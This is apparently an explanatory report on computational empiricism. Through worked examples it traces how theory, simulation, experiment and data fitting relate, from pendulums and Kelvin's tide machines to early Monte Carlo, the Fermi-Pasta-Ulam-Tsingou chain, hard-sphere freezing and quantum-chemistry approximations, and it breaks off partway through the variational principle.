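# Computational empiricism: theory, simulation and experiment in science done with AI models

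## What is computational empiricism, and how do theory, simulation and experiment differ?

Computational empiricism is a name for science that uses computing and data for tasks that scientists once expected to do by deduction from theory. Empiricism is the philosophical view that knowledge of the world comes from experience. Scientists now often draw on experience through a long calculation, which may follow a system forward step by step or fit a mathematical function to many past observations. For example, some weather centres now issue forecasts from programs that contain none of the equations of air flow and were instead fitted to about forty years of records.

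Accounts of scientific method long recognized two activities, theory and experiment. Simulation joined them just after the Second World War, in meteorology and nuclear physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026). The computer scientist Jim Gray later proposed data-intensive discovery as a "fourth paradigm". *Computocene* (2025), an essay on computing as a means of observation, describes this paradigm as a union of theory, experiment and simulation with large-scale data analysis. AI has called the list into question again. The International Science Council's *Types of AI and their use in science* (2025) describes AI as extending the traditional methods of theory and experiment. In *A new kind of science* (2026), the physicists Hansen and Succi ask whether science is turning from a search for causes into a search for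 correlations.

### Humphreys: the written form of the equations

*Computational empiricism* (1995), by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, criticizes the legacy of logical empiricism, a twentieth-century movement whose members tried to reconstruct each scientific theory as a logical system in which predictions follow from axioms. Philosophers call this the syntactic account of theories. A later rival, the semantic account, identifies a theory with the family of structures that satisfy it, so two sets of equations with the same solutions count as one theory, however they are written. Humphreys argued that computational science makes the wording important again, because differently written versions of the same theory can differ a great deal in use, and philosophers will miss this if they consider only what the versions have in common.

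The swing of a pendulum makes the point quickly. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, use conservation of energy to derive the period T, the time of one full swing there and back. For a pendulum of length L that starts at rest from an angle θ₀, with g for the acceleration of gravity, they get

T = 2√2 · √(L/g) · ∫ dθ / √(cos θ − cos θ₀), with θ running from 0 to θ₀.

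A change of variable turns this raw form into a tidier one:

T = 4 · √(L/g) · ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), with φ running from 0 to 90 degrees and k = sin(θ₀/2).

The two lines are mathematically equivalent, but a computer works out an integral by cutting the range into slices and adding them up, and the quantity to add in the raw form grows without limit as θ approaches θ₀. For a pendulum 1 m long released at 60 degrees, the true period is 2.15 s. Ten equal slices of the raw form, each measured at its midpoint, give 1.96 s. The tidy form gives 2.15 s with only three evaluations, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

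Humphreys returned to the subject in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), a reply to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulation raises new philosophical problems. They had compared an ordinary pendulum, which has a tractable equation, with a double pendulum, one hanging from the end of another, whose equation only a computer can handle. They argued that using a computer doesn't change what the equation's terms mean, so it doesn't change how the equation relates to the world. Humphreys replied that a theory can have a completely specified meaning and still be impossible to apply. A weather model that needed a million years of computer time would be useless for prediction, however clear its terms were.

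The reply seems right about prediction. But Frigg and Reiss are right that a theory's symbols still refer to the same things when the method of solution changes. Much of the disagreement is about whether "relating a theory to the world" includes the work of calculating numbers from it. For a working scientist, it obviously does. Humphreys also held that many steps of this work are now hidden from the people who depend on it, a problem that has its own literature.

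According to Thagard's review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, the book's view is that computation extends mathematics as instruments extend the senses. Thagard's one reservation is that the book gives too little weight to explanation compared with prediction.

### Montévil: a regime that does without reinterpretation

The theoretical biologist Maël Montévil worries about explanation, and his essay *Computational empiricism* (2021), in the online journal *Philosophy World Democracy*, uses the same phrase as a criticism. He calls computational empiricism the reigning *épistémè* of the sciences, Michel Foucault's word for the mostly unspoken assumptions that determine what counts as knowledge in a given period. Under it, he argues, scientists get credit for producing data and running computations on them, but very little for rethinking what the data mean.

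Montévil's first example is the research article. Since the 1940s and 1950s, most journals, especially in biology and medicine, have adopted a fixed order of introduction, methods, results and discussion. The article narrows from a broad question to one small finding and then widens again. This suits an author who wants to add a finding to an accepted framework, but it leaves no place to argue that the framework is wrong. Such an argument has to draw on many findings and several fields at once, and the format already scatters the meaning of a single measured quantity over three sections. The biologist Peter Medawar called the format fraudulent in 1964 because it makes authors pretend to collect facts with an empty mind. Montévil also criticizes the statistical test, which he thinks many authors now run mechanically without understanding the concepts behind it. He adds that most of the remaining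 synthesis happens in review articles, which journals do not class as original research unless they contain a new calculation.

The second part of his argument concerns models, each of which deals with a narrow phenomenon, such as the paths of the Earth and the Moon or the electrical pulse of a nerve. When a model is based on an established theory, its features have meaning well beyond that phenomenon. Without such a theory, modellers choose features ad hoc and check only the fit to data, and contradictory models accumulate because nobody feels obliged to reconcile them.

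Montévil uses Max Planck's work to show why the difference between modelling and theorizing matters. Planck supposed that energy comes in small packets to account for measurements of radiation. He later described this as "a purely formal assumption" that he had not thought about much. Montévil classes this step as modelling. It grew into quantum theory only because physicists went on to rethink observation, determinism and even the nature of physical objects in light of it.

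The example separates models from theories very well, but it is weaker support for the diagnosis. Planck's packets caused trouble because they contradicted a classical physics that people had worked out in detail. Nothing in the story shows that a physicist with a similar idea today would find nobody willing to do the later work. The rest of the evidence is of the same kind, consisting of publishing norms, quotations and well-chosen cases. Montévil gives no figures for how many papers offered new theory in 1950 and how many do now, or for how theoretical manuscripts fare with editors. He grants that physicists tend to get round the standard format, but bases this on "a brief investigation". His picture of biomedical publishing is plausible, but for the sciences as a whole it remains a testable hypothesis.

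Humphreys and Montévil contradict each other less than their tones suggest. Humphreys complained that philosophers' picture of science contained too much logical reconstruction, while Montévil complains that science itself now contains too little conceptual work, and both could be right. The legal scholar Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, uses "computational empiricism" differently, applying it to software that infers personality or criminal tendency from images of people, and to the belief that only computation on very fine measurements can reveal what somebody is really like.

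Here, "computational empiricism" broadly means using computing and data for work that was once done by deduction from theory. Using the term does not imply that this change is progress or decline, or that data have brought about the "end of theory", a slogan that Montévil himself treats as a polemic.

### Five terms

A *theory* is a body of general laws and concepts from which people can derive statements about many particular cases. Newtonian mechanics is the standard example. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, calls a law like F = ma a template because it yields no prediction about any particular object until a physicist specifies the force F, such as gravity or the pull of a spring.

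A *model* is a simplified representation of one system, or one kind of system, that people use to reason about it. The ideal pendulum is the model that results from putting gravity into the blank and supposing that the weight is a point, the rod weighs nothing and there is no air. Humphreys calls suppositions like these construction assumptions. He pairs them with a correction set, the improvements a modeller would try on assumptions known or suspected to be false. For the pendulum, that set would include air drag and the weight of the rod. He had already argued in *Computational science and scientific method* (1995) that how someone builds a model is part of the justification for it.

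A *simulation* is a computer run that works out, step by step and approximately, how a model behaves. The result is approximate because a digital computer has to divide continuous time into steps, so it never strictly solves the original equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this narrow sense from a broad one, which covers the whole study around the run, from choosing the model to defending the conclusions. This report uses the narrow sense.

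An *experiment* is a deliberate intervention on a physical system to learn from its response. That response can reflect factors the experimenter overlooked, whereas a simulation's response can come only from the model, the numerical method and the computer. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this difference is, and some have argued that simulations are literally experiments.

Finally, a *learned model* is a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set by fitting it to examples, as in machine learning. Like other models, it represents a system, but nobody wrote down its assumptions about that system one by one. According to the encyclopedia, scientists mostly use simulation when they have established principles to start from, and often turn to machine learning when they do not know the causal relations. They increasingly combine the two.

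### How training works

Developers call the fitting *training*. They begin with examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as one day's weather with the next day's. They also choose the general form of a function with many adjustable numbers, which start at more or less arbitrary values, so the function's early answers are worthless. They measure its error as a single number, often the average squared gap between its answers and the right ones. The program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, thousands or millions of times, until the error stops falling.

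The developers then test the function on cases they kept out of training. This test is necessary because a function with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do very badly on other cases.

### One pendulum, four routes

Deduction is the quickest way to find the period of a pendulum 1 m long. For small swings, the sine of the angle is nearly equal to the angle, and with that replacement the equation of motion can be solved exactly by hand, giving T₀ = 2π√(L/g). With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the period is 2.01 s. The formula does not include the angle, so it gives the same period for every swing, which is wrong for large ones. Lima and Arun put the error above 0.1 per cent for releases beyond 7 degrees, and at about 15 per cent for a release at 90 degrees.

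Simulation keeps the sine in the full equation, where the angular acceleration at any moment is −(g/L) sin θ. If the weight is released at 60 degrees, the program computes an acceleration of 8.5 radians per second squared. After a hundredth of a second, the weight is moving at 0.085 radians per second and has moved about a twentieth of a degree. The program then recalculates the acceleration at the new angle and repeats the process. The weight passes its lowest point, a quarter of the way through the cycle, during the fifty-fourth step. With shorter steps, the computed time converges to 0.538 s for the quarter cycle and 2.15 s for the whole, in agreement with the integral. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007) recommends that students do a similar check, using its period formulas to test programs that simulate more complicated, chaotic pendulums.

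Timing a real pendulum should also give about 2.15 s if air resistance is small. Lima and Arun hung a 0.4 kg lead cylinder from 1.5 m of cotton sewing thread, because nylon had stretched too much. The weight cut a laser beam at the bottom of each swing, so electronics could time it to the millisecond. For releases up to 90 degrees, their periods were close to those of the full equation. Older stopwatch measurements were systematically too long for releases above 35 degrees, which Lima and Arun attributed to air resistance. The discrepancy gave physicists a reason to question the model's assumption that air resistance is negligible.

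The fourth route is to fit a curve without using the equation of motion. Suppose we have four error-free timings: 2.015 s for a release at 15 degrees, 2.041 s at 30, 2.086 s at 45 and 2.153 s at 60. The curve is T = T₀(1 + aθ²), where θ is in radians and a is the only adjustable number. The squared errors add up to 0.029 when a is 0, 0.0017 when a is 0.05 and 0.0077 when a is 0.1, and the best value is about 0.066. For a release at 50 degrees, which was held back from the fit, the curve gives 2.107 s and the true value is 2.106 s. The agreement breaks down outside the range of the examples.

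| Release angle | Small-swing formula | Full equation | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.01 s | 2.04 s | 2.04 s |
| 60° | 2.01 s | 2.15 s | 2.15 s |
| 90° | 2.01 s | 2.37 s | 2.33 s |
| 120° | 2.01 s | 2.75 s | 2.59 s |
| 150° | 2.01 s | 3.54 s | 2.92 s |

At 150 degrees, the curve underestimates the period by more than half a second. The period grows without limit as the release point nears the upside-down position, because a pendulum balanced exactly upside down would never fall. Swings of 60 degrees or less show almost no sign of this growth. The test at 50 degrees could not have caught the problem because it came from the same range as the examples.

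It would be too quick to conclude that derived formulas travel and fitted ones do not. The small-swing formula does worse than the curve at every large angle. In 1749 Bernoulli derived a better approximation, T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), which has exactly the shape of the fitted curve with a at 0.0625, and at 150 degrees it gives 2.87 s, a little worse than the fit. The advantage of Bernoulli's version lies elsewhere. It comes with a derivation, so a physicist can see which terms it leaves out, estimate in advance where they will start to matter and go back to the full equation when they do. Somebody who has only the four timings and the curve has no such warning, and can only collect timings at larger angles. (Even the curve owes something to physics, since a person who knew nothing about pendulums would have had no particular reason to pick the square of the angle.)

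The simulated period of 3.54 s applies to a pendulum with a weightless rod and no air. To check it, an experimenter has to replace the thread with a rigid rod, because a thread does not hold the weight to its circular path on releases above 90 degrees. The rod's own weight changes the period, so the result needs a correction.

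## What did physicists learn from computer runs before machine learning?

The curve fitted to four pendulum timings was inaccurate at large angles, where there was neither data nor theory to constrain it. A fitted formula can do much better when theory settles part of it beforehand. Tide tables used such formulas from the 1870s, long before electronic computers, and the parts that came from theory are easy to tell from the parts that came from data.

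### Tides

The pull of the moon and sun on the sea varies in regular cycles, whose lengths astronomers can calculate very precisely. The sea at any port rises and falls with the same periods, but its height is much harder to calculate. In an 1882 lecture, the physicist William Thomson, better known as Lord Kelvin, explained that the moon and sun together would raise a tide of about 3 feet if the water had time to settle into balance with their pull. It doesn't have time, so it overshoots and swings back and forth in its basin. As a result, Dover gets a tide of 21 feet while Portland, also on the English Channel, gets very little.

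In the 1860s Kelvin and his collaborators began to write the height of the water at time t as a sum of cosines:

h(t) = H₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + H₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

Each term, or constituent, has a speed ω, a height H and a delay g. The speeds come from astronomy. In *Tidal Computations and Predictions*, a guide to US Coast and Geodetic Survey practice, Paul Schureman described the periods as "fixed in advance by astronomical data". The heights and delays come from the port's tide gauge.

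*Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute* (Woodworth, 2020) lists the main lunar constituent of the tide at Liverpool with a period of 12 hours 25 minutes and a height of 3.13 m, and the main solar one with a period of exactly 12 hours and a height of 1.01 m. When the two are in step, they raise the water 4.14 m above its average level. About a week later they oppose each other and raise it only 2.12 m. This alternation of spring and neap tides follows from four measured numbers and two astronomical ones.

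Finding the measured numbers took a lot of arithmetic. Arthur Doodson, who ran the tidal work at Liverpool, started from a year of hourly readings, 8,640 in all. His staff, mostly women whose job title was "computer", laid cardboard stencils over the tables and multiplied the readings that showed through by small whole numbers. An experienced computer could extract the heights and delays of about 40 constituents in ten working days. This gave a function with some 80 adjustable numbers, fitted to thousands of examples. A machine then added the constituents together. In Kelvin's design, a cord passed over and under a row of pulleys, one for each constituent, which rose and fell at the right speeds. By 1882 he could draw a year's tide curve in about 25 minutes.

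Because the periods came from astronomy, one year of readings was enough to predict tides years ahead. If someone without astronomy had fitted the lunar tide at Liverpool with a period of 12.5 hours instead of 12.42, the fit would have looked good over a couple of days. But the error adds up with every cycle, and after about six weeks the formula would have predicted high water at low tide.

Theory was less useful in shallow water, where the wave changes shape and the sum needs extra terms. Doodson doubted that the machines could handle estuaries however many constituents they had. He had also found that his first two machines agreed with direct calculation to within 1.5 cm and one minute, but this showed only that they followed the formula, which itself had to be tested against tide gauge readings.

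### Monte Carlo

The designers of nuclear weapons had plenty of theory but could not calculate with it. When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which may bounce off other nuclei, be absorbed by them or split them in turn. According to *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, experiments at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, could not probe this process in enough detail, and theory quickly led to equations that nobody could solve.

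In remarks quoted by Eckhardt (1987), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled trying in 1946 to calculate the chance of winning a game of solitaire. After struggling at length with the combinations, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. John von Neumann adapted the idea to neutrons in a letter of 11 March 1947, which Eckhardt identifies as the first formulation of such a calculation for an electronic computer. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Nicholas Metropolis (1987) recalled naming the method after the casino because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money to gamble there.

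The program follows one neutron at a time. It picks a starting position and velocity, then draws a random number x between 0 and 1. The neutron travels a distance of −λ ln x before it hits a nucleus, where λ is the average distance between collisions. An x of 0.5 gives 0.69λ and an x of 0.05 gives 3.0λ, so short flights are more common than long ones, as in real metal. The program draws another random number to decide what happens at the collision. If the neutron scatters, the program gives it a new direction and speed. If it causes a fission, the program follows each of the new neutrons in the same way. After enough of these histories, the physicist counts how many neutrons there are and where.

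The unsolved equation describes the average behaviour of a very large number of neutrons. The program estimates that average from a sample of simulated neutron histories, using probabilities of scattering, absorption and fission taken from nuclear physics. If those probabilities are wrong, running more histories makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

The accuracy of the method is easy to work out for an estimate of π. A quarter circle of radius 1, drawn inside a square with sides of length 1, covers π/4 of the square, or about 0.785. If N points are scattered over the square at random, four times the fraction that land inside the curve is an estimate of π.

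Each point is a hit with probability p = 0.785 and a miss otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent points add, so the variance of the total count is Np(1 − p) and its typical error is the square root of that. Dividing by N turns the count into a fraction:

standard error of the fraction = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 10,000 points this is 0.0041, and multiplying by 4 gives 0.016, so about two runs in three will give a value between 3.125 and 3.158. A million points reduce the error to 0.0016. Because the error shrinks as one over the square root of N, each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many points.

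Random sampling is a poor way to calculate π, but it works well for problems with many variables. In 1949 Ulam and Metropolis gave the example of measuring a volume in twenty dimensions. Cutting each axis into ten parts produces 10²⁰ little cubes, far too many to check, whereas a sample of 10,000 points gives an estimate straight away, and its error depends on the number of samples rather than the number of dimensions. The method is less reliable for rare events. If a thousand simulated neutrons set out towards a reactor's shield and ten get through, the count of ten is uncertain by about three, or 30 per cent. Herman Kahn, of the RAND Corporation, promoted a remedy in which the program sends too many neutrons in the direction of interest and corrects for the bias at the end.

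The random numbers were not really random, because the computer calculated each one from the last. In von Neumann's scheme, it squared a number and kept the middle digits. The square of 1234, written with eight digits, is 01522756, which gives 5227, and 5227 gives 3215 in the same way. Von Neumann joked that anyone who made random digits by arithmetic was living "in a state of sin", and he asked only that the digits pass as random for practical purposes.

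The weapons work also showed early on that a large run could mislead physicists. In the spring of 1946, before Monte Carlo, Metropolis and Stanley Frankel reported a calculation on the ENIAC, the first electronic computer, that had used over a million punched cards. It left the physicists guardedly optimistic about a design for a hydrogen bomb known as the Super. In 1950 Ulam, working first with C. J. Everett and then with Enrico Fermi, did calculations small enough for desk machines and slide rules. They concluded that the Super would need a prohibitive amount of tritium to ignite and that the reaction would not spread. Larger electronic runs later gave the same results. The 1946 calculation had used too simple a model of the bomb.

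### The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou chain

Fermi, Ulam and John Pasta next used the laboratory's MANIAC computer on a problem in which they knew every force exactly because they had made the forces up. In their report, Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, describe a row of up to 64 equal masses joined by springs, with both ends fixed. If xᵢ is the displacement of mass i, its acceleration is

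(xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

The first bracket describes perfect springs, which pull in proportion to how far they are stretched. The second adds a small departure from that rule, and α sets its size. They kept the departure to about a tenth of the ordinary force. Mary Tsingou wrote and ran the code. The title page lists her as one of the four people who did the work, but not as one of the three who wrote the report. Dauxois (2008) argued in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* that her recognition was long overdue, and many physicists now add her name to the problem.

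With perfect springs, the chain has a set of pure vibrations, or modes. In mode 1 the whole chain swings as a single arch, in mode 2 as two half-waves, and so on, and each mode keeps its energy forever. The extra force lets energy pass between modes. Physicists expected it to end up shared equally among them, because statistical mechanics, the theory that derives heat and pressure from the motion of particles, assumes that a system left alone will eventually pass through all the states open to it. Fermi and his co-workers wanted to find out how long the sharing took, not to test whether it happened.

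In the first run they plotted, Fermi and colleagues started 32 masses in mode 1 and followed them for about 30,000 steps (some 160 swings). Energy began to move into mode 2, then mode 3, as expected, but the spreading stopped. Mode 2 grew until it held more energy than all the others together, and then mode 3 did the same. Only the first few modes exchanged much energy. Towards the end, mode 1 came back to within one per cent of its starting energy. They wrote that the results were "from the beginning, surprising to us".

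This surprise could easily have been a mistake in the program, so they checked that the total energy stayed constant and ran the same chain with perfect springs, whose motion they could calculate by hand. After 10,000 steps or more, the program's answer was still right to within about one per cent. They also changed the starting shape and tried two other kinds of extra force, and each time the energy stayed in a few modes.

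The explanation took ten years and another computer. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal showed that for long waves the chain approximately obeys an equation that two Dutch mathematicians, Korteweg and de Vries, had published in 1895 for waves in shallow canals:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + δ² ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

Here u is the height of the wave, the second term makes tall parts travel faster, and the third spreads short waves out. When Zabusky and Kruskal simulated this equation from a smooth starting wave, the wave broke up into a train of narrow pulses that passed through one another and came out unchanged. They named the pulses solitons. Because the pulses keep their shapes and speeds, they eventually return close to their original arrangement, and the starting wave almost reappears. Two years later, Kruskal and others found a way to solve the equation exactly.

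Other physicists used the chain to ask when energy does spread. In 1966 Felix Izrailev and Boris Chirikov argued that it spreads once the vibrations are strong enough to become chaotic. Scholarpedia's *Fermi-Pasta-Ulam nonlinear lattice oscillations* describes the problem as central to the theories of both solitons and chaos. The original result showed only that a weak extra force does not guarantee that energy spreads quickly. The run lasted 160 swings, so it could not rule out that the energy would spread after a million.

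### Hard spheres

The second famous surprise of the decade concerned freezing. The chemist John Kirkwood predicted that a crowd of hard spheres, which do nothing but bounce off each other, would freeze. Many of his colleagues found this hard to believe, because attraction between molecules seemed the obvious reason for a liquid to turn solid.

Hard spheres never attract or repel at a distance, so every arrangement without overlaps has the same energy, and the system is most likely to be in whichever type of arrangement can occur in the most ways. At low density, that type is disordered. When the spheres are tightly packed, disordered spheres jam, while spheres in regular rows each keep a little room to move, so there are more ordered arrangements than disordered ones. This argument makes freezing plausible, but it does not prove that a sharp transition occurs, and nobody could count the arrangements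 exactly.

Two groups of physicists tried to settle the matter by computer. Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth used Monte Carlo in 1954. Their program moved spheres by small random amounts, rejected any move that caused an overlap and averaged over the arrangements it visited. They found no transition. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright at Livermore used a method now called molecular dynamics. Their program calculated when the next pair of spheres would collide, moved all the spheres forward to that moment, updated the velocities of that pair and repeated the process. The pressures they calculated disagreed with the Rosenbluths'.

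The disagreement led the Los Alamos group to redo its own calculation. Wood and Jacobson (1957), in *Preliminary Results from a Recalculation of the Monte Carlo Equation of State*, reported that the earlier Monte Carlo runs had been too short. The Rosenbluths had worked mainly with 256 spheres, which took so much computer time that the simulation never got far from its starting arrangement. With 32 spheres and longer runs, the two methods agreed rather well.

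Both groups now found two pressures at the same density. The companion letter, *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System* (Alder and Wainwright, 1957), described a system that started as a crystal, stayed at the lower pressure for a long time and then jumped to the higher one. After the jump, spheres that had been confined by their neighbours could change places. The jump came after 400 collisions when the volume was 1.54 times that of the tightest possible packing, but after 75,000 when it was 1.53 times. The IBM 704 computed about 7,000 collisions an hour for 32 spheres, so a wait that long took almost eleven hours.

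By several accounts, a panel discussion in New Jersey that same year ended with a vote on whether hard spheres really freeze, and the audience split about evenly. The doubters had some grounds, since 32 spheres is a tiny system. Wood and Jacobson also saw at most three jumps in runs of 10 to 30 hours, too few to calculate how much time the system spends in each state. They wrote only that a transition was "strongly suggested" and that a proper answer would need faster machines.

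That answer came in 1968, when a Monte Carlo calculation of the entropy, which measures the number of available arrangements, found the densities at which solid and fluid can coexist. In the units of the 1957 letters, the solid has a volume of 1.35 and the fluid 1.50. This also explains why almost all the jumps in the first runs occurred above 1.50, where the crystal should melt. In 1986, nearly thirty years after those runs, Peter Pusey and Bill van Megen saw crystals form in a suspension of tiny plastic balls that behave almost like hard spheres.

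Monte Carlo averages over possible arrangements, and molecular dynamics averages over time as the spheres move. Statistical mechanics assumes that the two averages are the same. For the hard spheres they were, which Alder and Wainwright took as support for the theory. In the chain of springs, the energy had stayed in a few modes, and the same assumption had failed for as long as anyone could run the simulation.

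### Neither theory nor experiment

Galison uses the early Monte Carlo work to argue that simulation became a third kind of activity, which borrowed from theory and experiment but belonged to neither. It took equations from theory, along with some independence of place, since a program, like a formula, isn't tied to a particular physical sample and can in principle be used anywhere. Its working habits came from experiment. Simulators tracked down errors, repeated runs, checked that results stayed stable when they changed something irrelevant, and reported uncertainties. The physicist Keith Roberts advised treating a large calculation as a numerical experiment, with notebooks and control runs. Fermi and his co-authors had already written of establishing the rate of energy sharing "experimentally".

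Researchers also changed their models to suit the machine. In 1944 von Neumann wanted to calculate shock waves in a gas and found the standard equation unmanageable, so he replaced the gas with a row of beads joined by springs. He pointed out that the standard equation also distorts the gas, because it treats separate molecules as a continuous fluid. He thought that a hundred or so beads might be enough to represent some 10²³ molecules.

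Some users went further, among them the chemist Gilbert King, who claimed that Monte Carlo came closer to nature than any equation. His example was a drop of dye spreading along a thin tube, which the textbook approach describes by solving an equation for the dye's concentration. King would instead toss a coin for each molecule, move it one step right for heads or left for tails, and count where the molecules ended up. He held that real dye also moves by random steps, so the coin tosses imitate it directly while the equation only approximates it. The argument works quite well for dye and neutrons, but it doesn't apply to the twenty-dimensional volume, where there is no random process to imitate. Galison notes that the argument became harder to defend as uses like this one multiplied.

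Monte Carlo also had opponents. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called its randomness "a nuisance and a necessary evil" in 1954 and wanted as little of it as possible. The statistician John Tukey suggested using the method to find out what was going on in a problem and then giving the method up. Theorists continued to prize exact solutions, and decades later physicists were still arguing over whether a student who had only simulated an experiment deserved a doctorate. In a later reply to a critic, Galison described people who ran simulations as a "tertium quid", a third group that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted.

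Weapon designers, statisticians and industrial chemists disagreed about what Monte Carlo was, but work went ahead. Galison explains this with the idea of a trading zone, where peoples who share no language can still trade by developing a simple common jargon. The jargon of Monte Carlo covered sampling, random numbers and error reduction, and by the 1960s it had grown into a specialism with its own journals and experts.

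This account convincingly describes how the method spread, but it explains less about why people came to believe particular results. Physicists settled the hard-sphere case in a way that any theorist or experimenter would recognize. A second method gave a different answer, and Wood and Jacobson located and corrected an error. *How simulations become evidence* (Record, 2013) dates the wider change to the 1970s, by which time scientists regularly accepted simulation results that they would have treated only as aids to thought in the 1940s.

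### Equations written in advance

Someone using a learned model today is in a similar position to Alder and Wainwright in 1957. The computer produces numbers that nobody can derive by hand, so confidence in them has to come from checks. Some of the dangers are also the same. The Rosenbluths' runs looked steady because they had never left a small part of the possible arrangements, just as a pendulum curve fitted to small swings looks excellent when tested on other small swings.

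Unlike learned models, the chain and the spheres ran on equations that their programmers had written down beforehand. When the chain did something strange, the cause had to be the equations, the size of the time steps, a fault in the code or the length of the run, and a physicist could check each of these separately. Zabusky and Kruskal could work on the equations by hand and find the solitons in them. With a learned model, a strange result may also come from the training examples or from how the fit filled the gaps between them, and there is no short equation to study.

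Tide prediction falls between the two. Its 80 or so numbers come from data, as in machine learning, but each has a meaning an oceanographer can state, such as the height of the lunar tide at Liverpool, and the periods were known from astronomy before anyone read the gauge. Quantum chemists later used fitted constants in a similar way, because the equation they trusted took too much computation to solve.

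## How did chemists come to mix quantum theory with fitted numbers?

Quantum chemists trusted the equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, remarked that physicists already knew the basic laws of chemistry and that the remaining difficulty was that the equations were far too complicated to solve. The chemist Frank Neese opens his reflections in the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry* (2025) with this remark.

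For a molecule whose nuclei stay still, the equation is Ĥψ = Eψ. Here E is the energy, and ψ is the wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. The square of that number gives the probability of the arrangement. In units where the electron's mass and charge equal 1, the operator Ĥ is

Ĥ = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² − Σ Z_A/r_iA + Σ 1/r_ij

The first sum is the energy of the electrons' motion, the second is their attraction to the nuclei, and the third is the repulsion between each pair of electrons. Without the third, a chemist could solve for each electron separately, but with it the behaviour of every electron depends on where all the others are. A hydrogen atom has only one electron and so no repulsion term, which is why physicists can solve it exactly. Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that even helium requires approximation. Water's ten electrons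 have 30 coordinates, so a table of its wave function with ten points along each coordinate would have 10³⁰ entries.

The simplest serious approximation, the Hartree-Fock method, lets each electron respond only to the average position of the others. For the hydrogen molecule it gives a total energy of −1.134 hartrees (a hartree is 27.2 electronvolts), which is within 3.5 per cent of the exact answer, −1.174. But chemists want the energy of the bond, the small difference between the energy of the molecule and that of two separate atoms. For this, Hartree-Fock gives 3.64 electronvolts instead of 4.75, while chemists generally aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, or about 0.04 electronvolts. Methods that come close to that accuracy for larger molecules need rapidly increasing amounts of computation. With the most popular of them, a version of coupled cluster, doubling the size of the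 molecule multiplies the work by about 128.

These calculations are all *ab initio*, or from first principles. Their only physical inputs are the charges and masses of the particles and a few universal constants, although the chemist still chooses the approximations. A *semi-empirical method* takes its form from theory and some of its numbers from measurement.

### One number from the laboratory

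In the early 1930s, Erich Hückel developed a simple semi-empirical method for flat carbon rings. In benzene, each of the six carbon atoms contributes one electron that can spread around the ring. Hückel kept two quantities, the energy α of such an electron on a single carbon atom and the energy β that links neighbouring atoms, and set everything else to zero. The six electrons then have a total energy of 6α + 8β. In three separate double bonds they would have 6α + 6β, so spreading around the ring stabilizes benzene by 2β.

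The 2 in 2β comes from theory, but the size of β depends on effects that Hückel left out, so chemists get it from experiment. Adding hydrogen to one ordinary double bond in a ring releases 28.6 kilocalories per mole, so three should release 85.8, but benzene releases only 49.8. Setting the missing 36 equal to 2β makes β about 18. For naphthalene, two rings joined along an edge, the algebra gives 3.68β, or 66 kilocalories, compared with about 61 from measurements of its heat of burning. For anthracene, with three rings, it gives 96 against about 84. The β fitted to benzene therefore works tolerably for naphthalene and less well for anthracene.

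Later semi-empirical methods kept more of the theory and fitted more constants. But the theory a method leaves out can matter more than the quality of its constants. The extended Hückel method, popular in the 1960s, leaves out the repulsion between individual electrons, so it gives the same energy to two states of a molecule that differ only in whether two electrons have parallel or opposite spins.

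### The hydrogen molecule

The hydrogen molecule has only two electrons, so chemists could try to solve the full equation for it. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the equation to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind. By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had calculated a binding energy of 4.454 electronvolts, compared with a measured value of 4.46 ± 0.04. Puchalski, Moszyński and Komasa (2023), in *From the Kołos-Wolniewicz calculations to the quantum-electrodynamic treatment of the hydrogen molecule*, credit much of this accuracy to a trial wave function that explicitly included the distance between the two electrons.

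In the 1960s theory and measurement gave different values for the energy needed to split the hydrogen molecule. Spectroscopists express energies in inverse centimetres (cm⁻¹), the number of light waves that fit into a centimetre. In 1960 Gerhard Herzberg, who ran the leading spectroscopy laboratory in Ottawa, and his colleague Monfils measured the energy as 36,113.6 cm⁻¹, give or take 0.3. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated about 36,117. The gap was about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of what chemists usually worry about. However, the calculated bond was stronger than the measured one, and an error in the calculation should have made it weaker.

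The reason is the variational principle. Any trial wave function is mathematically a mixture of the system's true states, and its energy is an average of their energies. An average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so a trial solution can never give too low an energy. The hydrogen atom shows this in miniature. Its true energy is −13.61 electronvolts. If we try a bell curve, exp(−ar²), as the wave function, the energy in hartrees is

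E(a) = 3a/2 − 2√(2a/π)

Setting a to 0.1 gives −9.65 electronvolts, 0.5 gives −10.30, and the best value, 0.283, gives −11.55. No choice of a gives a result below −13.61.

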